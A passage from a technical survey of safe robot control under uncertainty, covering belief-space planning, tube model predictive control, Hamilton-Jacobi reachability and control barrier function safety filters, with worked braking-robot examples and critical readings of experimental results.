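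The information-gathering controller is the new part. It uses a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that is positive away from a target and that the controller can always make smaller. The target here is a belief concentrated enough to act on. Vahs and colleagues measure concentration by applying conformal prediction to the particles, which gives a radius around the mean that contains the true state with, say, 99% probability. The belief is on target when this radius is below a chosen limit. At each measurement, the controller picks the action closest to the goal-seeking one that still satisfies

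expected next W ≤ c × present W

where W is the Lyapunov function and c is a number below 1.

Nobody could write down W by hand for a belief made of thousands of particles, so Vahs and colleagues learn it by reinforcement learning. In simulation, the agent pays a penalty of 1 plus its excess uncertainty at each measurement until it has located itself. W is the total penalty that the best policy can expect to pay, with later penalties discounted by γ = 0.99. By the definition of that total, the best action gives

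expected next W = (present W − present penalty)/γ

In a toy problem with two particles and a penalty of 1 per step, the largest W was 8.73. The expected next value of W is (8.73 − 1)/0.99 = 7.81, which is 11% lower, so the condition holds with c = 0.9.

The proof applies to the exact W, but the robot uses a neural network's approximation of it. Vahs and colleagues checked the approximation on 10,000 random beliefs in the toy problem. The decrease condition held in 98% of the cases where it should have, and the agent located itself in every run. They did not run this check on the much larger beliefs in their main experiments.

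### What the experiments found

The main comparison used two tasks, with 100 simulated runs each. In a one-dimensional light-dark task, the robot starts anywhere between −10 and 10 and must get within 1 of the origin while staying below 10. Its readings are most accurate at the edge of the forbidden region. In the antenna task, the robot moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. The two tree searches, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, come from Jamgochian and colleagues. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal and stayed safe.

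| Controller | Light-dark: reached goal | Stayed safe | Succeeded | Antenna: reached goal | Stayed safe | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, 1 s steps | 72% | 69% | 40% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| CPOMCPOW, 0.1 s steps | 52% | 86% | 47% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW, 1 s steps | 90% | 35% | 35% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1 s steps | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
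| Goal-seeking only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal-seeking and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal-seeking and information-gathering | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

The tree searches behaved as the argument about time steps predicts. Longer steps helped them reach the goal and made them less safe. (One sentence in the paper states this the wrong way round.)

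The partial versions are more informative because they differ from the full planner only in the controllers they lack. Without the safety filter, the robot in the light-dark task went to the edge of the forbidden region for its best readings and crossed it in 97 of 100 runs. With the filter but no information-gathering, it stayed safe in every run but reached the goal in 51, the same as with the goal-seeking controller alone. The mean of its starting belief in that task is 0, already inside the goal, so a controller that acts on the mean is unlikely to move the robot toward better readings. In the antenna task, the filter lowered the success rate from 33% to 5% because it correctly kept a badly localized robot away from the obstacles.

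In a third task, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and a setting determines how fast W has to fall. With the strictest setting, the path averaged 7.2 m in successful runs, and the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs. A looser setting let it delay some bumps until it was nearer the goal, which shortened the path to 4.2 m but reduced the share of safe runs to 88%. A designer would still have to choose between a shorter path and a safer one, and the architecture gives no rule for doing so.

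Vahs and colleagues tested the method on a platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, imitating a free-flying robot in a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. The platform detected bumps with its onboard motion sensor. The information-gathering controller, trained only in simulation, ran 10 times a second and the safety filter 50 times a second, with 8,000 particles. In one run, the platform bumped into the top wall to narrow its vertical position, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped again to confirm that it had reached the goal. In another scenario, it needed one bump from one starting point and three from another, with the same initial belief. These runs show that the method works in real time on a physical machine. They give little evidence of reliability, since the paper reports no success rate and the platform's velocity came from an external motion-capture system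 with artificial noise added.

### How far the comparison goes

The tree searches were given a reward of negative distance to the goal and a constraint on expected cost, but the experiment scored them on reaching the goal without ever entering the forbidden region. A search that stops near the goal earns a decent reward but scores zero, which may explain part of the antenna result. The layered controller also used a function trained in advance for each environment, while the searches planned from scratch with settings taken from an earlier paper. A fairer test would include a chance-constrained search with learned estimates, such as ConstrainedZero, which Vahs and colleagues cite but did not run.

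The safety guarantee for a whole mission is also weak. The bumper task required a risk limit of 10% between measurements, because with a lower limit the robot would not move from its initial belief. Over the 50 measurements of a 10-second run, this guarantees only a 0.9⁵⁰ probability of staying safe, about 0.5%. The robot stayed safe in up to 97% of simulated runs, so the bound is very pessimistic, and the evidence for the method comes from the simulations.

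No theorem covers the three controllers together either, and they can block one another. In one bumper run, the robot hit the right-hand wall and its belief split into clusters, one partly inside the goal. The goal-seeking controller pushed north-east, which would have taken many particles through the forbidden region, so the filter held the robot still until time ran out. As a partial remedy, Vahs and colleagues have the robot switch to the direction that reduces W fastest if W stops falling for one second. This freed the robot in their example, but they don't claim that it always will.

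Enwerem and colleagues take the opposite approach with the robot arm described earlier, putting performance and the risk of the worst outcomes into one optimization, which avoids conflicts between separate controllers. At each step, their controller simulates 64 candidate action sequences for 16 possible positions of the slot. It doesn't update its belief during a simulation, so it never plans a movement to see better. With 16 samples, the "worst 5%" is a single sample. Each decision took about 1.2 s, 24 times too long for real time. The success rate rose from 55% to 82%, but that is three more successes in 11 trials, which could easily be chance.

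A single search is still appealing because the layered system always applies the same risk limit between measurements, whether or not taking a risk would help. In the bumper task, the robot is in most danger at the start, when it hardly knows where it is. A planner with one risk limit for the whole mission could take most of the allowed risk on the first bump, which makes every later move safer, and almost none afterward. To do this, the planner must consider risk and information together. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* attempts this by putting a probabilistic constraint inside the tree search. Vahs and colleagues cite that method but tested only searches that limit expected cost, so their results don't settle whether three controllers are better than one good search.

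## How can a controller be made safe against every error within a bound?

Robust control needs only a bound on each error, whereas chance-constrained planners need a probability distribution to calculate risk. The designer specifies a set that should contain every error that can occur, then looks for a policy that keeps the system safe under all of them. Schoellig and colleagues put model errors and outside disturbances into the same set, so the method handles an unmodelled payload and a gust in the same way. In models with finitely many states, the set can contain transition probabilities instead.

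Suppose the braking robot's range sensor is off by at most 0.6 m and its brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s². On the worst floor the robot needs 0.67 m to stop, and the reading can be 0.6 m too long, so it must brake when the reading falls to 1.27 m. With a perfect sensor on the nominal floor, it could wait until 0.50 m. If the floor is nominal and the reading exact, the robot stops 0.77 m short and spends 7.7 s creeping to the wall. The 1.27 m threshold assumes that the robot reads its sensor continuously. At ten readings a second, it can travel 0.2 m between readings, which raises the threshold to 1.47 m.

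The robot can narrow the range of possible distances by combining readings. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (Matias and Silvestre, 2026) uses estimators that compute a set guaranteed to contain the true state, given bounds on the inputs and the noise. A reading of 3.0 m means the wall is 2.4 to 3.6 m away. After the robot drives 0.2 m toward the wall, the range is 2.2 to 3.4 m. If the next reading is 2.5 m, which allows 1.9 to 3.1 m, only distances from 2.2 to 3.1 m fit both readings.

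If no distance fits all the readings, one of the bounds must be wrong. If the sensor sticks at 3.0 m, as in the innovation example, the set of possible distances becomes empty after seven more readings, when the robot still has 1.6 m to stop.

### A tube around the plan

Errors add up when a controller plans many steps ahead. For example, a simpler robot might set its speed directly every 0.1 s and have wheels that slip by up to 2 cm per step. After 50 steps without correction, it could be 1 m from its planned position.

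Tube model predictive control (tube MPC) limits this drift by planning for an imaginary system without disturbances and using feedback to keep the real system close to it. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the method to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. For linear dynamics, the equations are:

next planned state = Az + Bv

action = v + K(x − z)

next deviation = (A + BK)(x − z) + w

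Here z is the planned state, v is the planned action, x is the real state and w is the disturbance. A and B describe how the state and action affect the next state, and K is the feedback gain.

Suppose the robot's feedback removes a fifth of the deviation at each step. The next deviation is then 0.8 times the current one plus the slip, which is at most 0.02 m, so the deviation never exceeds 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10 m. The tube consists of all positions within 0.10 m of the plan.

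The planner has to tighten its constraints to leave room for the tube. The planned position must stay at least 0.10 m from the wall. Feedback may also need to correct 2 cm in a step, which takes 0.2 m/s, so the plan can use only 1.8 m/s of a robot's 2 m/s top speed.

In the pendulum study, the tube's width at each step is its first-step width plus 0.815 times its previous width. The tube therefore levels off at 5.4 times its first-step width. Stronger feedback would make it narrower but use up more of the motor's range. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) chooses how much to tighten the constraints by solving an optimization problem before the controller runs.

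### Why the next plan always exists

A planner can choose an acceptable plan at every step and still reach a state where no acceptable plan exists. Suppose the braking robot is 0.45 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and plans only 0.2 s ahead. Continuing at that speed covers 0.40 m, so the plan contains no collision, but the robot already needs 0.50 m to stop. One step later, every possible plan contains a collision.

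Tube MPC prevents this with a terminal set, in which each plan must end. It is an invariant set for some simple controller, and it lies inside the tightened constraints. For a robot that can stop at once, being stationary at least 0.10 m from the wall would do. The planning problem then has a solution at every step if it has one at the first, a property called recursive feasibility. The proof builds a new plan from the old one:

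1. Remove the first action, which the robot has just carried out.
2. Keep the other actions, which already satisfy the tightened constraints.
3. Add one action from the terminal set's controller, which keeps the planned state in that set.
4. Check that the real state is still inside the tube around this plan. The feedback guarantees that it is, provided the disturbance stayed within its bound.

The planner may find a better plan, but it can always use this one. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) proves recursive feasibility this way for every disturbance within the bound. Its guarantee on actuator limits holds only if the calculated bound on the action is within what the actuator can deliver. Otherwise, engineers have to check the running system.

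Some versions restart each plan from the measured state and let the tube widen from zero along the plan. The proof must then show that the new tube fits inside the old one. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) proves this by induction. The new tube is no wider at any future time because it no longer allows for the disturbance in the step just completed.

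A planner can stay safe without finding the best plan, which helps when computing time is short. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) shows that its algorithm remains recursively feasible even if it stops early, provided the controller can keep the state within the original constraints despite any allowed disturbance.

### When the controller has only an estimate

Feedback on x − z requires the real state, which a robot with noisy sensors doesn't know. The output-feedback version of tube MPC uses an estimate and divides the deviation into two parts:

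state − plan = (state − estimate) + (estimate − plan)

The designer bounds each part and adds the two sets together to get a wider tube.

In the simplest case, the robot uses each range reading as its estimate. With a sensor error of at most 0.6 m, its deviation from the plan can reach 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 m. Averaging readings doesn't lower the 0.60 m, because every reading could be 0.6 m too long and still be within the bound.

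Measurement noise also affects the actions. A reading can differ from the plan by 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30 m, and correcting a fifth of that in one step would take 2.6 m/s, more than the robot's top speed. Correcting only 5% per step takes at most 0.8 m/s but widens the tube to 1.0 m. *Data-driven tube-based stochastic predictive control* (2021) therefore tightens its limits on the action to account for every possible measurement error. Future disturbances affect only later actions, so the paper allows a probabilistic limit for those.

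### Reachability as a game

Tube MPC can reject a state because its tube is too wide, even when another policy would be safe there. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is instead used to find every state from which some policy can guarantee safety. It treats control as a game in which the controller acts to avoid failure and the disturbance is chosen to cause it.

Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failed ones. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the value function in discrete time, which can be written as

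V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k + 1) }

with V(x, N) = ℓ(x) at the last step N. Here u is the action, w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. V is the smallest margin during the rest of the run if the controller makes the best choices and the disturbance is as bad as possible. A computer calculates V backwards from the last step. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, from which the controller cannot guarantee safety.

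For the braking robot, ℓ is the distance d to the wall. If the horizon is long enough for the robot to stop, V = d − v²/6, the distance left after stopping on the worst floor. V is negative if the robot needs more room than it has. We can check the formula over one step of 0.1 s, with the robot starting 0.70 m from the wall at 2 m/s.

| Action | Deceleration | Next distance | Next speed | Next value |
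|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 m/s² | 0.515 m | 1.7 m/s | 0.03 m |
| Brake | 5 m/s² | 0.525 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.15 m |
| Drive on | none | 0.50 m | 2.0 m/s | −0.17 m |

The worst outcome is 0.03 m if the robot brakes and −0.17 m if it drives on, so it should brake. It will then stop at least 3 cm from the wall. From 0.60 m the value would be −0.07 m, so on the worst floor the robot would already be too late to avoid hitting the wall.

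The minimum over w comes inside the maximum over u, so the disturbance can depend on the action just chosen. The guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that is worst for that action. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that this dependence doesn't mean a real disturbance reacts to the controller.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, and deriving a safe set from its solution requires care. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that published theorems for this step were missing conditions. In one counterexample, the disturbance can only be −1 or +1, and the old theorem classifies a state as unsafe although the controller can always escape from it. The error in a second counterexample is more dangerous,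 because the theorem implies that the controller can reach a target when the disturbance can prevent it. Both counterexamples concern states where the value is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues see no immediate concern for practitioners.

### Beyond a few dimensions

Solvers usually compute V on a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a fast solver for graphics processors. It solved a three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 ms with 51 grid points per dimension. A four-dimensional problem took 16 ms with 31 points per dimension and 222 ms with 51. At these speeds, a robot with few state variables can recompute its safe set as conditions change instead of relying on one computed before the mission.

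Faster hardware doesn't change the exponential growth. With 51 points per dimension and four bytes per point, a six-dimensional grid takes 70 GB, but the graphics card in these tests had 20 GB. A drone model with 12 state variables would take more than a billion terabytes.

One remedy is to split the problem into smaller ones, and Bansal and colleagues describe a way to do this for certain systems, including 6- and 10-dimensional quadrotor models. If the parts still depend on each other, the designer can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in another. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) proves that the result errs on the safe side, but it can be very cautious. If the braking robot's designer treated its speed as a disturbance between 0 and 2 m/s, the calculation would have to allow for a robot that never slows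 down, and no distance would be safe over a long enough horizon.

Another remedy is to train a neural network to approximate V, which Feng and colleagues did for problems with up to 80 dimensions. On the 80-dimensional problem, the network misclassified 2.1% of the failing states as successful. This is weak evidence about 80-dimensional problems in general, because that problem has a special structure that makes the exact answer available for comparison. In a 13-dimensional task in which a quadrotor had to fly through a gate, the network classified 3.73% of the state space as safe. A statistical test certified a subset covering 3.65%, with a violation rate of at most 1%. This result is useful, but it is a weaker guarantee than safety against every disturbance.

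Researchers can reduce the dangerous errors by training the network to overestimate the unsafe set. Existing methods that bound a network's error enlarge the whole unsafe set by the size of its worst error. *ConDR* (2026) instead trains the network towards a function whose unsafe set contains the true one. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested a related method on a simulated 10-dimensional quadrotor. Collisions occurred in 0.004–0.16% of runs, compared with 0.10–13.2% for DeepReach, an earlier neural method trained separately for each scene. The newer method recovered 99.5% of the reference safe set among sparse obstacles, but only 79% among dense ones.

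### What if the bound is wrong?

A worst-case guarantee doesn't cover errors outside the assumed set. If the range sensor's error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a reading has a 0.135% chance of being more than 0.6 m too long. Over 100 stops on the worst floor, the chance of at least one collision is 13%. The chance-constrained design that limited this risk to 1% used a sensor margin of 0.74 m, so it is more cautious here than the worst-case design.

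A larger bound reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. In *Safety Assurance of Stochastic Systems*, Chen (2025) gives the example of a quantity driven only by continuous Gaussian noise, whose worst-case reachable set is too large to be useful.

Estimating the bound from data makes the guarantee probabilistic. In *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025), the constraint tightening and the estimated disturbance range each have some probability of being too small. Recursive feasibility holds with a probability of at least 1 minus the sum of those two probabilities. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the next planning problem is feasible with at least a chosen probability. That guarantee covers one step, so the risk can build up over a mission. *Self-Tuning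 Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) updates its uncertainty sets during operation.

The controller also needs a fallback for when a disturbance exceeds the bound and no plan satisfies the constraints. Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints, which penalize violations instead of forbidding them. In convex problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the plan violates a constraint only when no plan satisfies every constraint. A robot that can no longer avoid the wall would still get a plan that limits the violation.

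### The cost of assuming the worst

Even with correct bounds, the 1.27 m threshold is conservative, because it allows for the slowest braking and the longest reading on the same trip. If every deceleration from 3 to 5 m/s² is equally likely and the sensor error is Gaussian, a threshold of about 1.15 m gives the same 0.135% risk per stop that 1.27 m gives on the worst floor, and saves 1.2 s per trip.

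The waste grows with the horizon if nothing corrects the errors. With up to 2 cm of slip per step, the worst-case drift is 2 m after 100 steps and 200 m after 10,000. If the slips are independent and average zero, they partly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sums of independent bounded errors, then shows that the drift towards the wall has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 0.61 m after 100 steps, or 6.1 m after 10,000.

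The first reply to this objection is feedback, which kept the robot's tube at 0.10 m for any horizon, though it works less well when readings are poor or the actuator is weak. It is also a strong assumption that errors are independent from step to step. If a worn tyre makes the robot slip in the same direction at every step, the drift really can reach 2 m.

### Tubes that hold with a stated probability

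A probabilistic tube contains the whole path with a chosen probability, so it can exist even when the noise is unbounded. Suppose the robot's slip is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm. With the feedback that removes a fifth of the deviation per step, the standard deviation of the robot's deviation settles at 1.7 cm. Allowing a 0.01% risk at each of 100 steps requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations, or 6.2 cm, which keeps the total risk below 1%.

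This calculation relies on linear dynamics. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, derive tubes for nonlinear systems. They separate disturbances that have a known bound but unknown statistics from random noise, which may be unbounded. Their method has three steps:

1. Remove the random noise from the model but keep the bounded disturbances.
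2. Calculate a distance r such that the real path stays within r of the noise-free path with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Shrink the safe set by r and check that the noise-free path stays inside it for every bounded disturbance.

The last step is an ordinary worst-case problem, so an engineer can use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or MPC to solve it.

The method is useful only if r is small. For a discrete-time system, the bound at a single step t is

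r = σ √[ (L²ᵗ − 1)/(L² − 1) × (ε₁n + ε₂ ln(1/δ)) ]

where σ measures the size of the noise, n is the number of state variables, and ε₁ and ε₂ are constants that depend on a tuning parameter. L limits how fast two noise-free paths can separate. If it is below 1, the paths converge and r levels off. To cover all T steps with the union bound, the engineer replaces δ with δ/T.

Older bounds used Markov's inequality, which needs only the average squared deviation, and their width grows with √(1/δ). The new width grows with √ln(1/δ). Chen compares the two factors at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, where the older one is 100,000 and the new one is 4.8. At δ = 1%, they are 10 and 2.1. The full formulas contain other constants, so these factors show how fast the tubes widen as δ shrinks, not their actual widths.

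In continuous time the union bound fails because there are infinitely many moments to cover. Liu and colleagues instead track an exponential function of the deviation whose expected growth they can limit. A martingale inequality then bounds the probability that this function ever crosses a chosen level. When neighbouring paths neither converge nor separate, the tube for the whole path is no wider than the bound at its final moment. For converging paths, the same argument can give a tube that is far too wide. Dividing the time into short intervals fixes this, and in one 10 s example it reduced the main factor in the width from 148 to 3.3.

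The discrete-time version was tested on a simulated chain of three masses joined by springs and dampers. With the older Markov-based tube, the MPC problem had no solution for any δ below 4%. With the new tube, the controller ran at δ = 0.2%, and all 3,000 simulated runs satisfied the constraints. A true risk of 0.2% would have produced about six failures, so the new tube is probably still somewhat wider than necessary.

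The result depends on a correct noise model. A probabilistic tube designed for independent slips would not cover the worn tyre, which pushes the robot the same way at every step. The designer would have to treat the tyre's effect as a bounded disturbance and allow for its full worst case.

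## How can each action be checked just before it is carried out?

Tube methods build safety into the planner. But a robot's actions may also come from a learned policy or a person with a joystick, and neither plans inside a tube. A safety filter covers these cases by checking each action just before the robot carries it out. The task controller proposes an action, and the filter passes it on unchanged or replaces it with the closest action that keeps the robot safe. The safety argument then rests on the filter alone, however badly the task controller behaves. (For models with finitely many states, engineers call such a filter a shield and compute it in advance.)

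### A speed limit that depends on distance

The most widely used test relies on a control barrier function (CBF), written h(x), which is non-negative on safe states. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. Under this rule h can fall quickly while it is large, but it cannot fall at all once it reaches zero. After a time t it is still at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

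Suppose the braking robot sets its speed v directly. If h is the distance d to the wall, h changes at the rate −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. For α = 1 per second and an exact reading of 1.5 m, the speed limit is 1.5 m/s. The filter leaves the task controller's command unchanged if it proposes 1 m/s, but reduces a command of 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s.

For a general machine, engineers write the rate of change of the state as f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The rate of change of h then has two parts, L_f h(x), which the action cannot affect, and L_g h(x)u, which is the action's contribution. The filter solves

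minimize |u − proposed u|² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

This is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u. Computers solve such problems in milliseconds. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) note in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that with a single constraint, the solution has an explicit formula. If the proposed action misses the constraint by s, the filter adds s × L_g h/|L_g h|² to the action. For the robot, s is 0.5 and L_g h is −1, so the filter reduces the speed from 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s.

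### Keeping a backup plan ready

A predictive safety filter checks a proposed action by predicting the state it would lead to and searching for a backup plan that takes the robot from there to a terminal set, such as the states in which it is standing still. If the filter finds a plan, it stores the plan and the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the robot follows the plan stored at the previous step. The robot therefore always has a safe action available, for the same reason that the next plan always exists in tube MPC.

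The original robot drives at 2 m/s, checks every 0.1 s and is guaranteed a deceleration of at least 3 m/s². One more step at full speed covers 0.2 m and stopping takes another 0.67 m, so the filter lets the robot drive on as long as the wall is at least 0.87 m away. Starting 2 m from the wall on the worst floor, the robot drives for 0.6 s, then brakes and stops 0.13 m from the wall after a total of 1.3 s. Under the rule v ≤ d, it would need 2.7 s to get that close.

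The barrier rule is slower because it limits the robot's speed long before the robot has to brake. However, it needs only the present state and one small calculation, while the predictive filter has to solve a planning problem at every step. If someone can find a barrier that includes the stopping distance, it can recover most of the lost time.

### Subtracting the worst sensor error

Both filters so far assume the robot's state is known exactly. If the range reading can be up to 0.6 m too long, the wall may be only 0.9 m away when the reading is 1.5 m, so the speed limit drops from 1.5 to 0.9 m/s. The robot then stops when its reading falls to 0.6 m. If that reading is 0.6 m too short, the wall is still 1.2 m away.

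Measurement-robust CBFs generalize this subtraction. Let a(x) stand for L_f h(x) + αh(x) and b(x) for L_g h(x), and let A and B limit how fast each can change with the state. If the estimate x̂ is off by at most ε, a sufficient condition for safety is

a(x̂) + b(x̂)u − ε(A + B|u|) ≥ 0

For the robot, A is α and B is zero, which gives the 0.9 m/s limit. When B is not zero, the subtracted term grows with the size of the action. Near states where b is small, a stronger action can then lose more margin than it gains, and no action may satisfy the condition. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that a measurement-robust CBF may not exist even when an ordinary CBF does.

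Their alternative, the robust CBF, can be designed without knowing ε in advance. It adds a fixed safety term to the constraint, for example γ₁|L_g h| + γ₂|L_g h|². If errors are small, the robot is still guaranteed to stay in the original safe set. Larger errors expand the guaranteed set by an amount that can be calculated. With γ₁ = 0.4 and γ₂ = 0.1, the braking robot's rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5, so the robot still avoids the wall if its distance reading is 0.5 m too long. If the reading is 0.6 m too long, the guaranteed set extends 0.1 m beyond the wall, and the designer would have to place the boundary 0.1 m in front of the wall to compensate. If actions are unlimited, the filter can always find one that satisfies the constraint, but the designer still needs the error bound to know whether the robot will hit anything.

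### When the possible states need opposite actions

A less wasteful approach is to require the CBF condition directly for every state that fits the readings. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, show how this can fail. One of their examples has a single state x that drifts away from zero at a rate equal to x, plus whatever the action adds, and it must stay between −1 and 1. With h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the condition is

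1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0

Suppose the estimate is zero and the error can be up to 0.7. If x is really 0.7, the condition requires u to be at most −0.34, but if x is −0.7, it requires u to be at least 0.34, and no action satisfies both. This conflict arises whenever the error can exceed 0.58, even though the estimate is in the middle of the safe set.

A filter that checks only the next action can steer the system into a region where no action is safe. In a second example, with two state variables and errors of up to 0.5 in each, a filter that found a safe action whenever one existed still led the system from several starting points to states where none did. No measurement-robust control barrier function (CBF) exists for this example at that level of error.

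The recursive framework adds a second barrier, h₂ = L_g h − e, where e is a small positive number. While h₂ is non-negative, a larger action always raises h, whichever of the possible states is the true one. The second barrier must also remain enforceable, which may require a third, and so on. The recursion ends if repeated differentiation eventually gives a quantity whose sign never changes, for example when h is a polynomial and the action always pushes in the same direction. In the two-variable example, two barriers were enough. With e = 0.1 and random errors of up to 0.5, the simulated system avoided both the unsafe states and the states with no safe action.

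The guarantee covers a smaller set than the original one, and the theory assumes a single action of unlimited size. The action the proof relies on grows as 1/e. In the example, a possible state with x₁ = x₂ gives a = −1, so with e = 0.1 the proof requires an action of at least 10. If the robot's motor could deliver only 5, the guarantee would not apply. The evidence so far comes from two small simulated systems.

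### Constraining the belief

Worst-case subtraction treats a 0.6 m error as seriously as a 0.1 m error. A belief CBF instead defines the barrier on the belief, so that the filter keeps the probability of being in an unsafe state low. For a Gaussian belief about the distance to the wall, Walia and colleagues use, in effect,

h = mean distance − c × standard deviation

The factor c comes from CVaR and is 2.67 for a 1% tail, compared with 2.33 for the chance constraint that they treat as equivalent. With a mean of 1.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.17 m, h is 1.05 m and the speed limit is 1.05 m/s. Growing uncertainty reduces h, just as approaching the wall does. If wheel slip makes the standard deviation grow by 0.1 m every second, the speed limit drops by 0.27 m/s to 0.78 m/s.

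For beliefs with several peaks, Vahs and colleagues apply the barrier to the particles of a particle filter. Between two measurements, their filter repeats these steps:

1. Move every particle with the dynamics model and record the lowest value of h that it has reached since the last measurement.
2. Rank the particles by this running minimum, from safest to least safe.
3. Keep the first (N + 1)(1 − δ) of the N particles, rounded up, where δ is the permitted risk. This is the conformal quantile.
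4. Find the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier constraint for each particle kept.

With 8,000 particles and a 1% risk, the filter keeps 7,921 particles and ignores the other 79. It ranks particles by the running minimum of h because a particle that crosses the boundary and returns has still failed. Ranking by the current value of h would limit the risk at each instant but not over the whole interval.

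For example, suppose nine particles place the wall at 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.9 m, and the permitted risk is 20%. The filter keeps eight particles and drops the one at 1.1 m. If we ignore process noise, the speed limit is then 1.3 m/s. The proof assumes the particles are independent draws from the true belief, but a real particle filter only approximates this.

The safety of a belief CBF depends on the estimator that supplies the belief. Walia and colleagues tested this with a sensor whose readings were 10% too high on average and whose random error grew with the quantity measured. When a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path, 14% of runs failed with an ordinary extended Kalman filter, and none failed with an estimator that modelled the sensor correctly. To exaggerate the effect, the researchers provided measurements only once every ten seconds. The better estimator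 corrected for both the 10% offset and the changing noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

In the simpler task, a robot had to approach a boundary at 5.0 without crossing it. The furthest it reached was 4.64 with the ordinary filter and 4.96 with the correct model. The ordinary filter kept the robot further back only by luck, because the sensor overstated how far the robot had gone. An offset in the other direction would have pushed the robot towards the boundary.

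### Avoiding an unknown number of objects

A robot may not know how many moving objects are around it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, represent the objects with particles whose weights add up to the expected number of objects. Under their model, in which objects are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that a danger zone is empty is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the total weight inside the zone. The risk that the zone contains an object is therefore at most τ exactly when Λ is at most ln(1/(1 − τ)). If 3,000 particles represent four objects, each particle stands for 0.0013 of an object, and a 5% risk limit allows at most 38 particles in the zone.

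The method merges the constraints on the retained particles into one smooth barrier and adds a few more constraints when particles tie at the threshold. The calculation took less than 5 ms on average.

In one simulation, a robot had to keep four moving objects in its camera's view. The comparison methods reduced the particles to one position per object and then applied an ordinary CBF.

| Filter | Runs out of 100 in which an object left the view |
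|---|---|
| Full belief, 1% risk level | 0 |
| Full belief, 20% risk level | 5 |
| Most heavily weighted particle for each object | 31 |
| Mean position of each object | 49 |

This is good evidence for using the whole belief, since every filter received the same particles. The obstacle-avoidance results are harder to interpret because the comparison method ignored the obstacles' velocities. Across three scenes with 100 runs each, the belief filter collided in 0–1% of runs and the comparison method in 19–64%, but much of that difference may come from predicting the obstacles' motion. The robot also took longer to reach the goal with the belief filter. In the scene where cylinders moved head-on towards the robot, it took 4.1 s instead of 2.4 s, and 8% of runs timed out, compared with none for the comparison method.

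Han and colleagues then tested the filter on an underwater robot with a 3D sonar that took five scans a second. In a head-on approach, the robot moved aside early enough, while the comparison method let it come too close. In another test, a person steered the robot at about 0.2 m/s towards wooden laths and a second robot, and the filter kept it at a safe distance. These are demonstrations without failure rates, and the robot got its own position from motion-capture cameras.

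### Random disturbances and the average of the barrier

Gusts and wheel slip act after the filter has approved an action. For noise with no upper limit, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, require the barrier condition to hold on average:

expected next h ≥ r × present h

Here r is the share of h that must remain after one step. The rule v ≤ d, checked every 0.1 s, corresponds to r = 0.9.

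The condition leads to a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. Suppose h never exceeds M, and define

W = M/r^K − h/r^k at step k

W is never negative, because h is at most M. On average it never rises, because h/r^k on average never falls. If h becomes negative at any step, W exceeds M/r^K. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative quantity that never rises on average exceeds a level λ with probability at most its starting value divided by λ. Setting λ = M/r^K gives

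P(unsafe within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h₀/M) r^K

where h₀ is the starting value of h.

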